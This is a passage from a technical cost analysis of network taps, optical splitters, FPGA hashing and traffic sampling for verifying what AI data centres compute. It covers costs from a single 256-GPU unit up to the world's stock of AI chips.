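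At full load, this traffic would fill a 28-terabyte hard drive in about a second. Hashing it all would save the verifier most of that storage, but would require one $5,000 FPGA for every 400 Gb/s. A unit would need 512 FPGAs, which would cost $2.56 million, or 21% of the unit's cost. The prover would also have to keep the original traffic or regenerate it exactly.

Ordinary data centres rarely have as much internal bandwidth to monitor as AI data centres. Cisco (2026) puts the bandwidth of a traditional rack at 3.2 to 12.8 Tb/s, compared with well over 100 Tb/s for a rack on the internal network of an AI data centre.

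### Sampling the compute fabric for $25,000

Cankaya's sampling design needs a splitter on every link and an optical circuit switch that passes light from one randomly chosen link at a time to a receiver and an FPGA. The splitters are cheap. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors from both sides can examine under a microscope.

| Part | Assumed cost per 256-GPU unit |
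|---|---|
| Optical circuit switch with 256 inputs | $10,000–15,000 |
| FPGA | $5,000 |
| Receiver, any amplifier, splitters and joints | $5,000–10,000 (the remainder) |
| **Total** | **about $25,000** |

The switch has the least certain price. Cankaya extrapolates from a 64-input switch that sells for about $5,000. Four of those would cost $20,000 at retail, so the estimate depends on a large volume discount. Larger switches are also new. Molex, a maker of optical and electrical connectors, demonstrated one in 2026 while it was still supplying samples to customers ahead of general sale.

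The parts for a site with 200,000 GPUs, or about 781 units, would cost about $19.5 million. That is 22 times Cankaya's estimate for the edge taps, even though those taps hash all the traffic and these parts would hash only a small sample.

### How small is the sample?

Cankaya gives two sampling figures that appear to conflict. The switch selects one link in 256, or about 0.4% of the links, but the FPGA has to process only 0.01% of the traffic:

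0.01% × 204.8 Tb/s ≈ 20 Gb/s

The 0.4% is the share of links whose light reaches the receiver, and the 0.01% is the share of data that the tap hashes or saves. A busy link delivers 400 Gb/s in one direction, so the tap would use about 5% of what it receives and discard the rest.

The FPGA could handle more traffic, since Cankaya's edge design uses the same class of chip to hash 400 Gb/s. The main constraints are the optical parts and evidence storage. Saving the sampled data itself at 20 Gb/s would fill a 28-terabyte drive about every three hours, so the tap would have to save samples less often or delete them once a trusted facility had checked them.

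Even so, a 0.01% sample can be enough. The data on these links consists of tensors, large arrays of numbers that are effectively unique to the computation that produced them. One gradient tensor reflects at least one batch of training data, and one slice of a model's working memory can identify a conversation tens of thousands of tokens long. If 1% of the tensors came from a hidden job, about 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, which the facility would then have to recognise. At 20 Gb/s, a tap could collect 300 one-gigabyte samples in two minutes, although spreading them over many links and days would make them harder to evade. Re-running the computations to check the samples would take much longer.

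### Does one fibre carry the whole link?

The $25,000 estimate budgets for one switch input per link, but many links use several fibres. A 400G-DR4 module, the type Cankaya prices for the edge taps, splits its data across four fibres in each direction. Juniper, a network equipment maker, describes 800-gigabit modules that spread eight 100 Gb/s lanes over several fibres. A tap that read only one of these fibres would get scattered fragments of each tensor. Cankaya lists this "fiber striping" among the unresolved problems.

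Reading all four fibres of a 400G-DR4 link at once would take four synchronised 256-input switches. At Cankaya's prices, the switches would cost $40,000 to $60,000 and the whole sampler $50,000 to $70,000, about 0.4% to 0.6% of the unit's cost. Operators could instead fit modules that send all the lanes down a single fibre in each direction, using different colours of light. Cankaya prefers these "duplex" optics partly for this reason.

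Watching one direction is enough if every unit has a sampler, because the traffic that leaves one unit is the traffic that enters another.

### Hashing all the storage traffic

Cankaya thinks a verifier could hash all the traffic on the storage fabric, because it comes in short bursts and the links are idle most of the time.

A unit has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s, with a combined capacity of 25.6 Tb/s. DeepSeek's documentation for its 3FS file system shows traffic peaking at about 40 gigabytes a second but averaging only about 3. Cankaya assumes average use of 6% of capacity and provides processors for twice that:

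12% × 25.6 Tb/s ≈ 3 Tb/s

Several units would share a bank of FPGAs, so that one unit could use the shared capacity for a burst while another was quiet. The operator would therefore have to avoid running every storage link at full speed at once. Cankaya considers this a minor constraint, but it would matter after a power cut, for example, when reloading all the units at once would be limited to about an eighth of full speed.

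Each link needs a receiver fast enough for its peak traffic, so links cannot share receivers. Cankaya allows for 64 receivers of 400 Gb/s. Ordinary transceivers would cost about $30,000 in total, and simpler receive-only devices about $20,000. If the storage fabric has no fibre suitable for splitting, 64 twin transceivers at $585 each would add $37,440, which Cankaya rounds to $40,000.

| Storage-fabric parts per unit | Low | High |
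|---|---|---|
| Three to six FPGAs | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 64 receivers | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total with suitable fibre already in place** | **$35,000 (0.3%)** | **$60,000 (0.5%)** |
| Replacement optics | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total with replacement optics** | **$75,000 (0.6%)** | **$100,000 (0.8%)** |

Cankaya puts the cost at 0.3% to 0.5% in the main text, but an appendix gives 0.6% to 0.75% for sites that already have suitable fibre. The listed parts support the lower range for those sites, and the higher range is close to the cost with replacement optics.

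Three to six FPGAs may be too few for the 3 Tb/s at the edge. Cankaya uses one for every 400 Gb/s there, and at that rate 3 Tb/s would need eight ($40,000). Three to six could still work, because hashing and parsing 400 Gb/s uses less than a quarter of the chip's logic, but each FPGA would have to take in 500 to 1,000 Gb/s.

The 64 receivers also cover traffic in only one direction. Loading a dataset and saving a model send data in opposite directions, so seeing both would require 128 receivers. That would raise the total with suitable fibre to between $55,000 and $90,000, or about 0.5% to 0.75%.

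### Can the links spare the light?

All these estimates assume that the live links keep working after a splitter takes some of their light. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), which add up along the link. A loss of 3 dB halves the light, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it.

Take a 500-metre single-mode link with the 2.7 dB allowance that can apply to 400G-DR4. The cable loses 0.4 dB per kilometre, or 0.2 dB in total. A typical layout has four connections that lose 0.35 dB each, or 1.4 dB. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light costs the live link 0.46 dB, plus up to 0.2 dB for imperfections and 0.1 dB for two joints:

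2.7 − 0.2 − 1.4 − 0.76 = 0.34 dB to spare

Cankaya treats a spare margin under 0.5 dB as infeasible and one from 0.5 to 1.5 dB as marginal. Cankaya nevertheless rates single-mode links between units as suitable for a 10% splitter under either cabling layout, which would require a larger allowance than the one in this example. Running the cable directly, with two connections instead of four, would leave about 1 dB to spare. Keeping all four connections but diverting only 5% of the light would leave about 0.6 dB.

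Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some receivers got much less light than others. Lasers also weaken with age. A brief fault on one link can interrupt a training job that spans thousands of GPUs. If splitters reduced productive time by just 0.1%, a unit earning $100,000 a day would lose $36,500 a year, which is more than the cost of the parts for its compute-fabric sampler.

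The diverted light also has to be strong enough to read. With a 10% splitter, the best suitable laboratory receiver that Cankaya found would get between 0.3 dB too little light and 2.7 dB more than it needs, depending on the transmitter. Those figures exclude losses in the optical switch. A 2 dB loss there would change the range to between 2.3 dB too little and 0.7 dB more than needed. Avalanche photodiodes, more sensitive detectors that manufacturers already use in long-distance modules, would gain about 2.4 dB, just enough to cover the 2.3 dB shortfall.

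Faster links make the problem worse. The next generation sends twice as many light pulses per second in each lane, and the best published receiver at that speed would be 2.2 to 5.2 dB short even before the switch. Those links would almost certainly need an amplifier. Cankaya treats splitting at current and next-generation speeds as an open question and reports that the engineering company Amodo Design is working on it. The answer will determine whether internal taps will be ready to deploy soon or a verifier should concentrate on the edge.

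### Why is multimode fibre harder to split?

Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, so light can take only one path through it. Multimode fibre has a core of about 50 micrometres and works with cheaper lasers, so operators often use it for short links within a unit. Light takes many paths through the wider core and arrives slightly spread out in time, which limits one common type of 400-gigabit link to 100 metres.

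Multimode links have less light to spare. Cankaya finds that a live multimode link could tolerate only a splitter that diverts 5% of the light, and only with direct cabling. The diverted light would be 13 dB weaker than the original signal, and Cankaya knows of no amplifier that works for these fast signals at multimode's usual wavelength. A verifier could probably insert the splitter without breaking the link but would be unable to read the diverted signal.

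Companies sell multimode taps. NEOX Networks' *NEOXPacketRaven Multimode Fiber Network TAPs* (2026) advertises passive models for links of up to 400 gigabits a second, and ShowMeCables' *Passive Optical Taps* lists a 12-fibre multimode model that diverts 2% of the light, giving a signal 17 dB weaker than the original. Multimode fibre can therefore be split, but a particular AI cluster may not have enough light to spare.

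Datasheets also show higher losses for multimode. Profitap's *MOD-TAP* (2017) lists the loss on the live link for taps that divert 20% of the light as 1.8 dB for multimode and 1.2 dB for single-mode. Even the single-mode tap would break the link in the worked example, which had only 1.1 dB left for a splitter.

### Replacing the optics

A verifier who wants to sample multimode links has to replace the fibre and the transceivers at both ends with single-mode versions. Cankaya estimates that retrofitting would cost about 1% of the data centre's total cost, compared with about 0.1% if the buyer specified single-mode from the start. Traffic often crosses several layers of switches, and only one layer needs this change.

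Retrofitting the 256 links, which have 512 ends, would take 256 twin transceivers. At $585 each, they would cost about $150,000, or 1.25% of the unit's cost. Adding the $25,000 sampler brings the total to $175,000, or almost 1.5%, which matches the top of Cankaya's range for the compute fabric. If the operator instead bought 512 single modules at $450, the price Cankaya assumes for the edge, the total would be about $255,000, or 2.1%.

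A buyer who chooses single-mode transceivers at the outset pays only the difference in price between the two types, whereas one who retrofits them pays for a complete new set and discards working parts. For that difference to add only 0.1% to the unit's $12 million cost, it would have to total $12,000, or about $47 per twin transceiver, so the two types would have to cost nearly the same. Cankaya quotes the fibre manufacturer OFS as saying that single-mode transceivers typically cost 1.5 to 5 times as much as multimode ones. Even at 1.5 times, the difference would be about $195 per twin transceiver, or 0.4% of the unit's cost in total.

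This expense should fall over time. Standards bodies are focusing on single-mode fibre for the next generation of links, and many operators will install it whether or not anyone plans to monitor the links.

The verifier could also monitor traffic in the network card, before it is converted to light. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card can process up to 800 Gb/s and already contains programmable processors and encryption hardware. This would avoid the loss of light, but the verifier would have to trust a complex chip from one manufacturer, which the splitter designs are meant to avoid.

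### Copper links inside racks

The copper cables in an Nvidia NVL72 rack have a combined bandwidth of 130 terabytes (1,040 terabits) a second, about five times the 204.8 terabits a second that a 256-GPU unit can exchange with other units. Because this traffic runs over copper, a verifier cannot tap it by splitting an optical fibre. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions of network taps to need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

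At the speed of the newest links, copper can weaken a signal by up to 45 dB, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of its power. The receiver needs elaborate digital processing to reconstruct the data, so a tap would need the same processing and would then have to send out a fresh copy. Cankaya describes two ways to do this.

Data is already in digital form inside a switch, so Nvidia could add a circuit to its switch chips that copies a sample to a monitoring port. The circuit would take up little space on the chip and would not slow the live traffic. But it would require a new chip design, which only Nvidia could make, and racks already in use would presumably need new switches.

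A verifier could also work with a company that makes retimers, which are chips that clean up and resend a signal partway along a copper link. Cankaya expected Credo's retimer for the newest link speed to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each, and faster ones will probably add more. A message between accelerators crosses two cables, one on each side of a switch, so retimers on both would add at least 120 nanoseconds. Standard retimers also don't output their digital copy of the signal, so the manufacturer would have to add an output for the tap.

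Cankaya expects either method to be costly and complex, but does not estimate a price. Cankaya also expects it to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

The groups of accelerators that share these links are growing. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, and its planned successor, the NVL576, would have about 150 terabytes. Cankaya thinks a single NVL576 could train a model that counts as frontier today, so an entire training run might send no data over optical links outside the rack.

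Manufacturers disagree about how long copper links will remain in use. Molex's *Performance Evaluation and Modulation Strategies for 448G Interconnects* argues that copper remains attractive for links twice as fast as today's, if engineers can solve the design problems. In Gazettabyte's *Ayar Labs prepares to fulfil its optical input-output (I/O) vision*, Stojanovic of Ayar Labs predicts groups of 1,000 to 10,000 GPU dies connected by optical links. Each company sells the technology it favours. A move to optics would make splitters possible in principle, but the links would be even faster and have less light to spare.

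Encryption could also make a copy of the traffic useless. Nvidia is extending encryption to storage traffic and to the links between its accelerators. Cankaya reports that Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between their accelerators. The prover can give the trusted facility the keys later if they are held on its own servers, but if the keys never leave secure hardware inside the chips, even the prover cannot decrypt the copy.

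### Google's TPU pods

Google's pods do use optical fibre, but the signal is difficult to split. Each fibre carries light in both directions at the same wavelength, so a tap would need a circulator, a device that separates the two directions but loses a lot of light. Google also routes the traffic through its own optical circuit switches, which already cause much of the light loss that each link can tolerate. Within a pod, the smaller blocks of TPUs are connected by copper, so the problems of the NVL72 apply there too.

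A verifier could ask Google to replace the optics with modules that use a separate fibre for each direction. But this would double the number of optical switches that a pod needs, because the current optics send both directions down one fibre. Faster modules might solve this by carrying the same data over fewer links. All these options depend on Google's cooperation, and Cankaya gives no cost or lead time for them.

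Tapping only the links between pods would be much easier but would reveal less. A pod is so large that a developer could complete a frontier training run inside one, and a verifier would then have to rely on the edge and storage taps.

### Comparing the tap points

Based on Cankaya's quantities, sampling the compute fabric and hashing the storage traffic would cost $60,000 to $85,000 per unit at a site that already has single-mode fibre in the right places. That is 0.5% to 0.7% of the cost of the whole facility, or 0.8% to 1.1% of the cost of the computing hardware alone. Replacing the optics in both fabrics would raise the cost to $250,000 to $275,000, or 2.1% to 2.3% of the facility and 3.1% to 3.4% of the computing hardware. These figures exclude installation.

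Most passive taps are placed on the links between switches, according to Siemon's *Optical Network Tapping*. In an AI cluster, Cankaya considers the links between a unit's upper and lower layers of switches the lowest practical place to monitor the compute fabric. The percentages in the table are shares of the whole facility's cost.

| Tap point | What the verifier sees | Method | Cost of parts | Readiness |
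|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre edge | Users' requests, answers and administrators' commands | Active taps that hash everything | 0.01% | Main parts on sale; nobody has built the complete device |
| Storage fabric, single-mode | Datasets read, models loaded and saved | Splitters and shared FPGAs that hash everything | 0.3–0.5% | Parts on sale; splitting at full speed still needs testing |
| Storage fabric, multimode | Same | Same, after replacing one layer of optics | 0.6–0.8% | Same, plus a retrofit |
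| Compute fabric between units, single-mode | Gradients and other tensors that units exchange | Splitters on every link and a random optical switch | 0.2%, or 0.4–0.6% with four fibres per direction | Large optical switches are new; splitting at full speed still needs testing |
| Compute fabric within a unit, multimode | Tensors that servers in the same unit exchange | Same, after replacing one layer of optics | About 1.5%, or 0.3% if the buyer specifies single-mode at purchase | Same, plus a retrofit |
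| Copper links inside racks | Tensors that accelerators in the same rack exchange | Modified switch chips or retimers | No estimate | At least a year before manufacturing, with the chip maker's help |
| Links inside a Google TPU pod | Tensors that TPUs in the same pod exchange | New optics, plus copper taps within smaller blocks | No estimate | Needs new designs and Google's cooperation |

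## How much do the cost estimates depend on assumptions about traffic?

The cost of edge taps hardly depends on how much text, images or video a data centre sends to its users. Traffic would have to reach about 10,500 times Cankaya's base estimate before the parts cost 1% as much as the facility. Training one model across several sites can generate more traffic than that. The cost of taps inside the data centre depends mainly on the share of traffic they must hash. Storage costs are far more sensitive to traffic. If the prover has to keep a year's edge traffic, the hard drives alone reach 1% of the facility's cost at little more than twice the base traffic.

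### The break-even point at the edge

Cankaya's active tap needs one $5,000 FPGA and two $450 transceivers for each 400 Gb/s link:

$5,900 ÷ 400 Gb/s = $14.75 per Gb/s

One per cent of the $9.3 billion estimate for Colossus 1 is $93 million, which would pay for:

$93 million ÷ $14.75 ≈ 6.3 million Gb/s = 6.3 petabits a second (Pb/s)

That is about 10,500 times the base case of 600 Gb/s, and about 105 times the 60 Tb/s figure that includes the hundredfold safety margin. It works out to 31.5 Gb/s for each of the 200,000 GPUs, compared with 3 megabits a second (Mb/s) in the base case.

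At higher prices, the parts reach the 1% threshold with less traffic. With three FPGAs per link at the retail price of $8,556 each, plus four transceivers, the parts cost about $69 per Gb/s and reach 1% at 1.35 Pb/s, or 6.8 Gb/s per GPU. Comparing the cost of the parts with that of the computing hardware alone lowers either threshold by a third.

The speed of the servers' ports limits how much data a site can send out, and therefore how much monitoring it can cost. In *Meta's H100 clusters*, Lockwood describes eight-GPU servers with two 400 Gb/s ports on the outward-facing network, or 100 Gb/s per GPU. If every port ran at full speed and all the data left the building, a site with 200,000 GPUs would need $295 million of parts, or 3.2% of the site's cost. A site that only answers users would fall far below this maximum.

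### Text, images and video

Without the packaging, each token would take about four bytes instead of 250, and the whole site would send out only 9.6 Gb/s. One link could easily carry that, so the verifier would need one fewer tap, saving $5,900.

Incoming prompts add more traffic than the published estimates suggest, but not enough to matter. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that prompts 20 times as long as the answers would add a tenth to the traffic. They count one byte per prompt token. At four bytes per token, the prompts would add 80 bytes for every 200-byte output message, or 40%. Uploaded files could add more traffic. Cankaya's note assumes 10,000 requests a second for 100,000 GPUs, so if every request came with a 10-megabyte file, a site with 200,000 GPUs would receive 1.6 Tb/s.

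Cankaya ran Z-image, a fast, lightweight image generator, on H100 GPUs and found that it produced about 300 times more output data per GPU-hour than a language model. Cankaya does not state whether the language model's output was measured as bare text or with its packaging, but adds that the packaging on streamed tokens inflates text by a similar order of magnitude, which suggests bare text. In that case, a site that made only images would send out 2.9 Tb/s, about five times the base case. If the packaging was included, the site would send out 180 Tb/s, three times the traffic the safety margin allows for, but the taps would still make up only 0.03% of the facility's cost.

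Cankaya gives no figure for video, but a deliberately extreme case sets a rough upper limit. Uncompressed high-definition video, with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 24 frames a second, requires 1.2 Gb/s. If every GPU produced such a stream in real time, the site would send out 239 Tb/s, and the break-even point would still be 26 times higher.

### Moving data and models in bulk

Datasets and model weights are large, but operators move them only occasionally. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes and would cross the edge in about nine minutes at 600 Gb/s. A site that imported a petabyte every day would average 93 Gb/s. It would have to move 68 exabytes (68 million terabytes) a day to reach the break-even point.

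Taps have to handle peak as well as average traffic, and some transfers cannot be delayed. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe how Meta divides a training run into "replicas", groups of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its whole replica restarts and fetches the model's current state from a healthy replica within tens of seconds. For a model with three trillion parameters and 12 bytes of state per parameter, the state is 36 terabytes. If the healthy replica is in another building, transferring this in 20 seconds takes 14 Tb/s. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. These bursts would exceed the capacity of taps sized for the base case, but the safety margin would cover them.

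### Training one model across several sites

Training across sites can exceed the break-even point because operators build the links between sites to carry the gradients that GPUs exchange at every training step. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a planned one-gigawatt cluster spread over several buildings, with a network capacity of 16 to 48 Pb/s between each pair of data-centre regions. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) similarly states that the bandwidth between training clusters may reach petabytes a second (one petabyte a second is 8 Pb/s).

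Hashing everything that Meta's links could carry between two regions would take $236 million to $708 million in parts, or 2.5% to 7.6% of the $9.3 billion that Colossus 1 cost. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt site costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, and the taps would be 0.4% to 2% of that. A region with links to several others would need more taps, although one set can serve the regions at both ends of a link. Gradients also travel in both directions, and if each direction needed its own FPGA, the parts would cost $27.25 per Gb/s of one-way capacity instead of $14.75.

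Actual traffic is much lower on average than the capacity of the links. In the largest test by Salpekar and colleagues, 98,000 H100s in four buildings trained a model with "several trillion parameters", in 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. A training step took about 20 seconds. At the end of each step, every GPU passed gradients around a ring of 12 GPUs, one from each replica. Assume three trillion parameters and two bytes per gradient:

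6 terabytes ÷ 8,192 GPUs ≈ 732 megabytes per GPU

732 megabytes × 22/12 ≈ 1.34 gigabytes sent per step

1.34 gigabytes ÷ 20 seconds ≈ 0.54 Gb/s

The factor is 22/12 because a ring of 12 needs 22 rounds, each moving a twelfth of the data. Even if all of this traffic crossed between buildings, it would be less than a fiftieth of the break-even rate. With three replicas in each building, the operator could arrange the ring so that only four of its 12 connections crossed between buildings, which would cut the average to 0.18 Gb/s.

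But the gradients move in bursts. In a separate benchmark, GPUs in different zones of the network exchanged data at 320 to 360 Gb/s. GPUs on Meta's network could not all do this between buildings at once, because those links have 2.8 times less capacity than the links within a zone. If each GPU has a 400 Gb/s port, as in the servers that Lockwood describes, its share of the capacity between buildings is about 143 Gb/s. That is 4.5 times the break-even rate and about 265 times the average load. The cost of tapping therefore depends on whether the taps must keep up with full-speed bursts.

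Some training methods need far less traffic between sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that low-communication training needs about 13.1 megabytes a second for each group of chips. With 128 chips in a group, a site with 200,000 chips would exchange at most 164 Gb/s with other sites, about a quarter of the base case. Operators can also divide the model's layers between sites, so that the sites exchange only the results at each boundary. *Scaling Routers with In-Package Optics and High-Bandwidth Memories* (2026), a network-design study, gives each site a connection of about 40 Tb/s for this kind of training, which is within Cankaya's margin.

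The table rounds up to whole 400 Gb/s links and uses Cankaya's prices for a site with 200,000 GPUs.

| Assumption | Traffic per GPU | Total traffic | Cost of parts | Share of $9.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text at 4 bytes per token | 0.05 Mb/s | 9.6 Gb/s | $5,900 | under 0.001% |
| Low-communication training across sites | 0.8 Mb/s | 164 Gb/s | $5,900 | under 0.001% |
| Text at 250 bytes per token (base case) | 3 Mb/s | 600 Gb/s | $11,800 | under 0.001% |
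| A 10-megabyte file with every request | 8 Mb/s | 1.6 Tb/s | $23,600 | under 0.001% |
| Images, at 300 times bare text | 14 Mb/s | 2.9 Tb/s | $47,200 | under 0.001% |
| Base case with hundredfold margin | 300 Mb/s | 60 Tb/s | $885,000 | 0.01% |
| Gradients between buildings, average load | 540 Mb/s | 107 Tb/s | $1.6 million | 0.02% |
| Images, at 300 times packaged text | 900 Mb/s | 180 Tb/s | $2.7 million | 0.03% |
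| Uncompressed video from every GPU | 1.2 Gb/s | 239 Tb/s | $3.5 million | 0.04% |
| **Break-even point** | **31.5 Gb/s** | **6.3 Pb/s** | **$93 million** | **1%** |
| Every outward-facing server port full | 100 Gb/s | 20 Pb/s | $295 million | 3.2% |
| Links between buildings at full capacity | 143 Gb/s | 28.6 Pb/s | $421 million | 4.5% |

### Sampling the links between sites

A verifier could avoid the highest costs by treating the linked sites as one cluster and sampling the traffic between them. Meta's 16 to 48 Pb/s would fill 40,000 to 120,000 400 Gb/s links. With one $25,000 sampler for every 256 links, the parts would cost about $4 million to $12 million.

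Sampling gives weaker protection here than inside a building, because the fibres leave the guarded area and a prover could divert data along the way. If a prover sent out a one-terabyte model once, a verifier that sampled 0.01% of the traffic in one-gigabyte pieces would have about a 10% chance of catching any of it. Meta also encrypts the links between regions, so the taps would have to sit before the encryption, or the prover would have to hand over the keys later.

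### Storing the traffic costs more than hashing it

The prover must keep, or be able to recreate, everything that the taps hash. At the €500 per 28-terabyte drive that Cankaya and colleagues assume, keeping 1 Gb/s of traffic for a year would take:

0.125 gigabytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.9 petabytes ≈ 141 drives ≈ €70,000

In the base case, the drives needed to store a year of traffic would cost almost 5,000 times as much as the tap parts, ignoring the difference between euros and dollars. They would reach 1% of the facility's cost at 1.3 Tb/s, only 2.2 times the base case. With a hundredfold margin, at 60 Tb/s, they would cost about €4.2 billion, or nearly half as much as the whole data centre. That would make year-long storage unaffordable, although the same margin barely affects the taps.

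For text, the prover can store less by keeping only the tokens and rebuilding the data they were packaged in when the verifier asks for it. Images are harder to shrink, and storing a year of them at 2.9 Tb/s would take about €200 million of drives. Storing the gradients in the table would take €7.6 billion of drives, so the prover would have to recreate them by repeating the computation. Keeping data for a month instead of a year would raise the 1% threshold to about 16 Tb/s. How long the prover must keep data therefore affects the total cost more than the price of an FPGA does.

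### How much of the compute fabric should the verifier sample?

Cankaya's $25,000 sampler is planned to hash 0.01% of the compute fabric's traffic, but its single FPGA could hash 20 times as much, or 0.2%. Above 0.2%, a 256-GPU unit would need more FPGAs as the sampling rate rises.

| Share of traffic hashed | Data rate | FPGAs | Cost of FPGAs alone | Share of $12 million unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
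| 0.01% | 20 Gb/s | 1 | $5,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.2% | 400 Gb/s | 1 | $5,000 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 2 Tb/s | 6 | $30,000 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 20.5 Tb/s | 52 | $260,000 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 204.8 Tb/s | 512 | $2.56 million | 21% |

Higher hashing rates also need more optical parts. To hash 1% of traffic, a verifier could divide the 256 links into six groups, each with its own FPGA, receiver and $5,000 64-input optical switch. This would cost about $90,000 to $120,000, or up to 1% of the unit's cost.

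The verifier may have little reason to sample above 0.01%, since at that rate the tap can already collect 9,000 one-gigabyte samples an hour, far more than anyone is likely to check. Storing the samples is the larger expense. At 20 Gb/s, drives for a week of data would cost about €27,000 per unit, slightly more than the sampler, and drives for a year of data would cost €1.4 million.

### How bursty is the storage traffic?

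Cankaya allows 3 Tb/s for the storage fabric, out of a possible 25.6 Tb/s, which is enough only if units use their links at different times. The table shows the cost of giving the verifier more capacity if it needs it, including $20,000 to $30,000 for receivers.

| Capacity provided | With FPGAs at 0.5–1 Tb/s each | Share of unit | With FPGAs at 400 Gb/s each | Share of unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
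| 3 Tb/s (12% of peak) | $35,000–60,000 | 0.3–0.5% | $60,000–70,000 | 0.5–0.6% |
| 6.4 Tb/s (25%) | $55,000–95,000 | 0.5–0.8% | $100,000–110,000 | 0.8–0.9% |
| 12.8 Tb/s (50%) | $85,000–160,000 | 0.7–1.3% | $180,000–190,000 | 1.5–1.6% |
| 25.6 Tb/s (full peak) | $150,000–290,000 | 1.2–2.4% | $340,000–350,000 | 2.8–2.9% |

Meta's training run is a partial check on whether the lower capacity is enough. Its GPUs save the model to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every half hour, and only one replica has to write the model's state. That replica has enough GPUs to fill 32 units. Assuming the same 36 terabytes as before, each unit would write about 1.1 terabytes, which would take three seconds at 3 Tb/s. The lower capacity therefore looks ample for saving models, even though a training run can make many units write at the same moment. Work that constantly reloads long conversations from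 storage would be more demanding, but Cankaya expects such transfers to be occasional and to affect only part of the fabric.

### How good are the traffic data?

Only a few inputs are measurements from working systems. DeepSeek measured its token rates and storage traffic, and Meta's engineers measured the training run. Cankaya, who develops the monitoring technology, chose the safety margin, the storage allowance and the sampling rate. Even the token rate varies between Cankaya's estimates, which use 1,000 tokens a second per GPU in one part of the note, about 1,500 in another and 2,000 in the paper with colleagues. Doubling the token rate makes no practical difference to the edge taps, but it would double the cost of storing the answers.

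The FPGA's speed matters more, because the low end of the storage estimate relies on chips that handle 1 Tb/s instead of the 400 Gb/s assumed at the edge. Handling 1 Tb/s would take about 30 hashing circuits, which would fit on the suggested chip and use roughly a third of its logic. But Cankaya bases the size and speed of each circuit on results from a different chip, and the two published tests of fast packet parsing that the note cites do not show one mid-range FPGA receiving, parsing and hashing 1 Tb/s. Even if FPGAs could handle that speed everywhere, hashing the whole compute fabric would cost about $1 million per unit, or 8.5% of the unit's price.

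Operators publish little about traffic between sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that joins its Fairwater data centres for training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre for this network in a year, but that length does not show how much data the fibre carries. *Scaling Routers with In-Package Optics and High-Bandwidth Memories* studies this kind of traffic with an invented workload, varying the load and the number of sites. Meta's 16 to 48 Pb/s is the most useful public figure, but it is a capacity, not a measurement of traffic.

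The result also depends on the cost of the site. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has cost $14.0 billion so far and projects that the total will reach $85.7 billion by the second quarter of 2028. The 1% threshold would rise with that total from 9.5 Pb/s to 58 Pb/s, so even hashing all 48 Pb/s would fall below it.

A month of byte counts from the outward-facing links of a few AI data centres would narrow the range of cost estimates most. Network switches routinely count the data passing through each port, so operators could supply the figures without installing new equipment or inspecting the content. The counts would need to separate users' traffic, bulk transfers and training between sites, and to record peaks second by second, because a monthly average would not show the gradient bursts. They would also help determine how much data a prover could hide in ordinary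 traffic, which Cankaya calls the most important unknown for relying on edge taps alone. A bench test of one FPGA at 400 Gb/s and then at 1 Tb/s would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty about the processors for the storage taps.

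## How do costs grow from one cluster to the world's stock of AI chips?

At Cankaya's prices, the parts to monitor 15 million H100-equivalents would cost $3.6 billion to $5.0 billion, and the parts for 100 million would cost $24 billion to $34 billion. Taps inside data centres make up more than 98% of both totals. The totals are based on every chip in the world being an H100 in a 256-GPU unit like those at Colossus 1. This overstates the number of links behind newer chips but leaves out the copper links inside their racks.

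### Links, sites and one-off costs

Most part counts scale with the number of links, and the number of FPGAs scales with the traffic they have to hash. Each extra unit needs another 256 splitters and an optical switch for its compute fabric, and 64 splitters and 64 receivers for its storage fabric. So ten times as many units need about ten times as many parts, and bulk discounts would not lower the price per part much because Cankaya's prices already assume large orders.

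Other costs scale with the number of sites. Every data centre needs guards, inspectors, a survey of its cabling and a minimum of edge equipment, however many chips it holds. A pair of edge taps costs $11,800, which is $5.90 per chip at a site with 2,000 chips and 6 cents at a site with 200,000.

Designing the devices and trying to break them are one-off costs. Cankaya suggests replacing the FPGAs with a custom chip at large volumes, and designing that chip would be another one-off cost. A fleet of 15 million H100-equivalents would need 234,000 to 410,000 FPGAs for its internal taps. If a custom chip were $1,000 cheaper than an FPGA, it would save $234 million to $410 million across the fleet, but only $3 million to $5.5 million at a single site with 200,000 GPUs. A pilot project would therefore probably use FPGAs, while a worldwide scheme might save enough to cover the cost of designing a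 custom chip.

### How large is the world's stock of AI chips?

The 15 million figure comes from Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate in *AI Chip Sales*. The estimate counts chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, including those not yet running in a data centre. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but Epoch AI expects this to make little difference because sales have grown so fast. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

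Other figures for around the end of 2025 are higher. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports 17.1 million H100-equivalents, from Stanford University's AI Index. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, gives 21.3 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, up from about 2.5 million in early 2024. Timing may explain most of the 4.2 million gap between the two. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in that quarter, or 65.5% of the total, which implies about 4.5 million for the five companies together.

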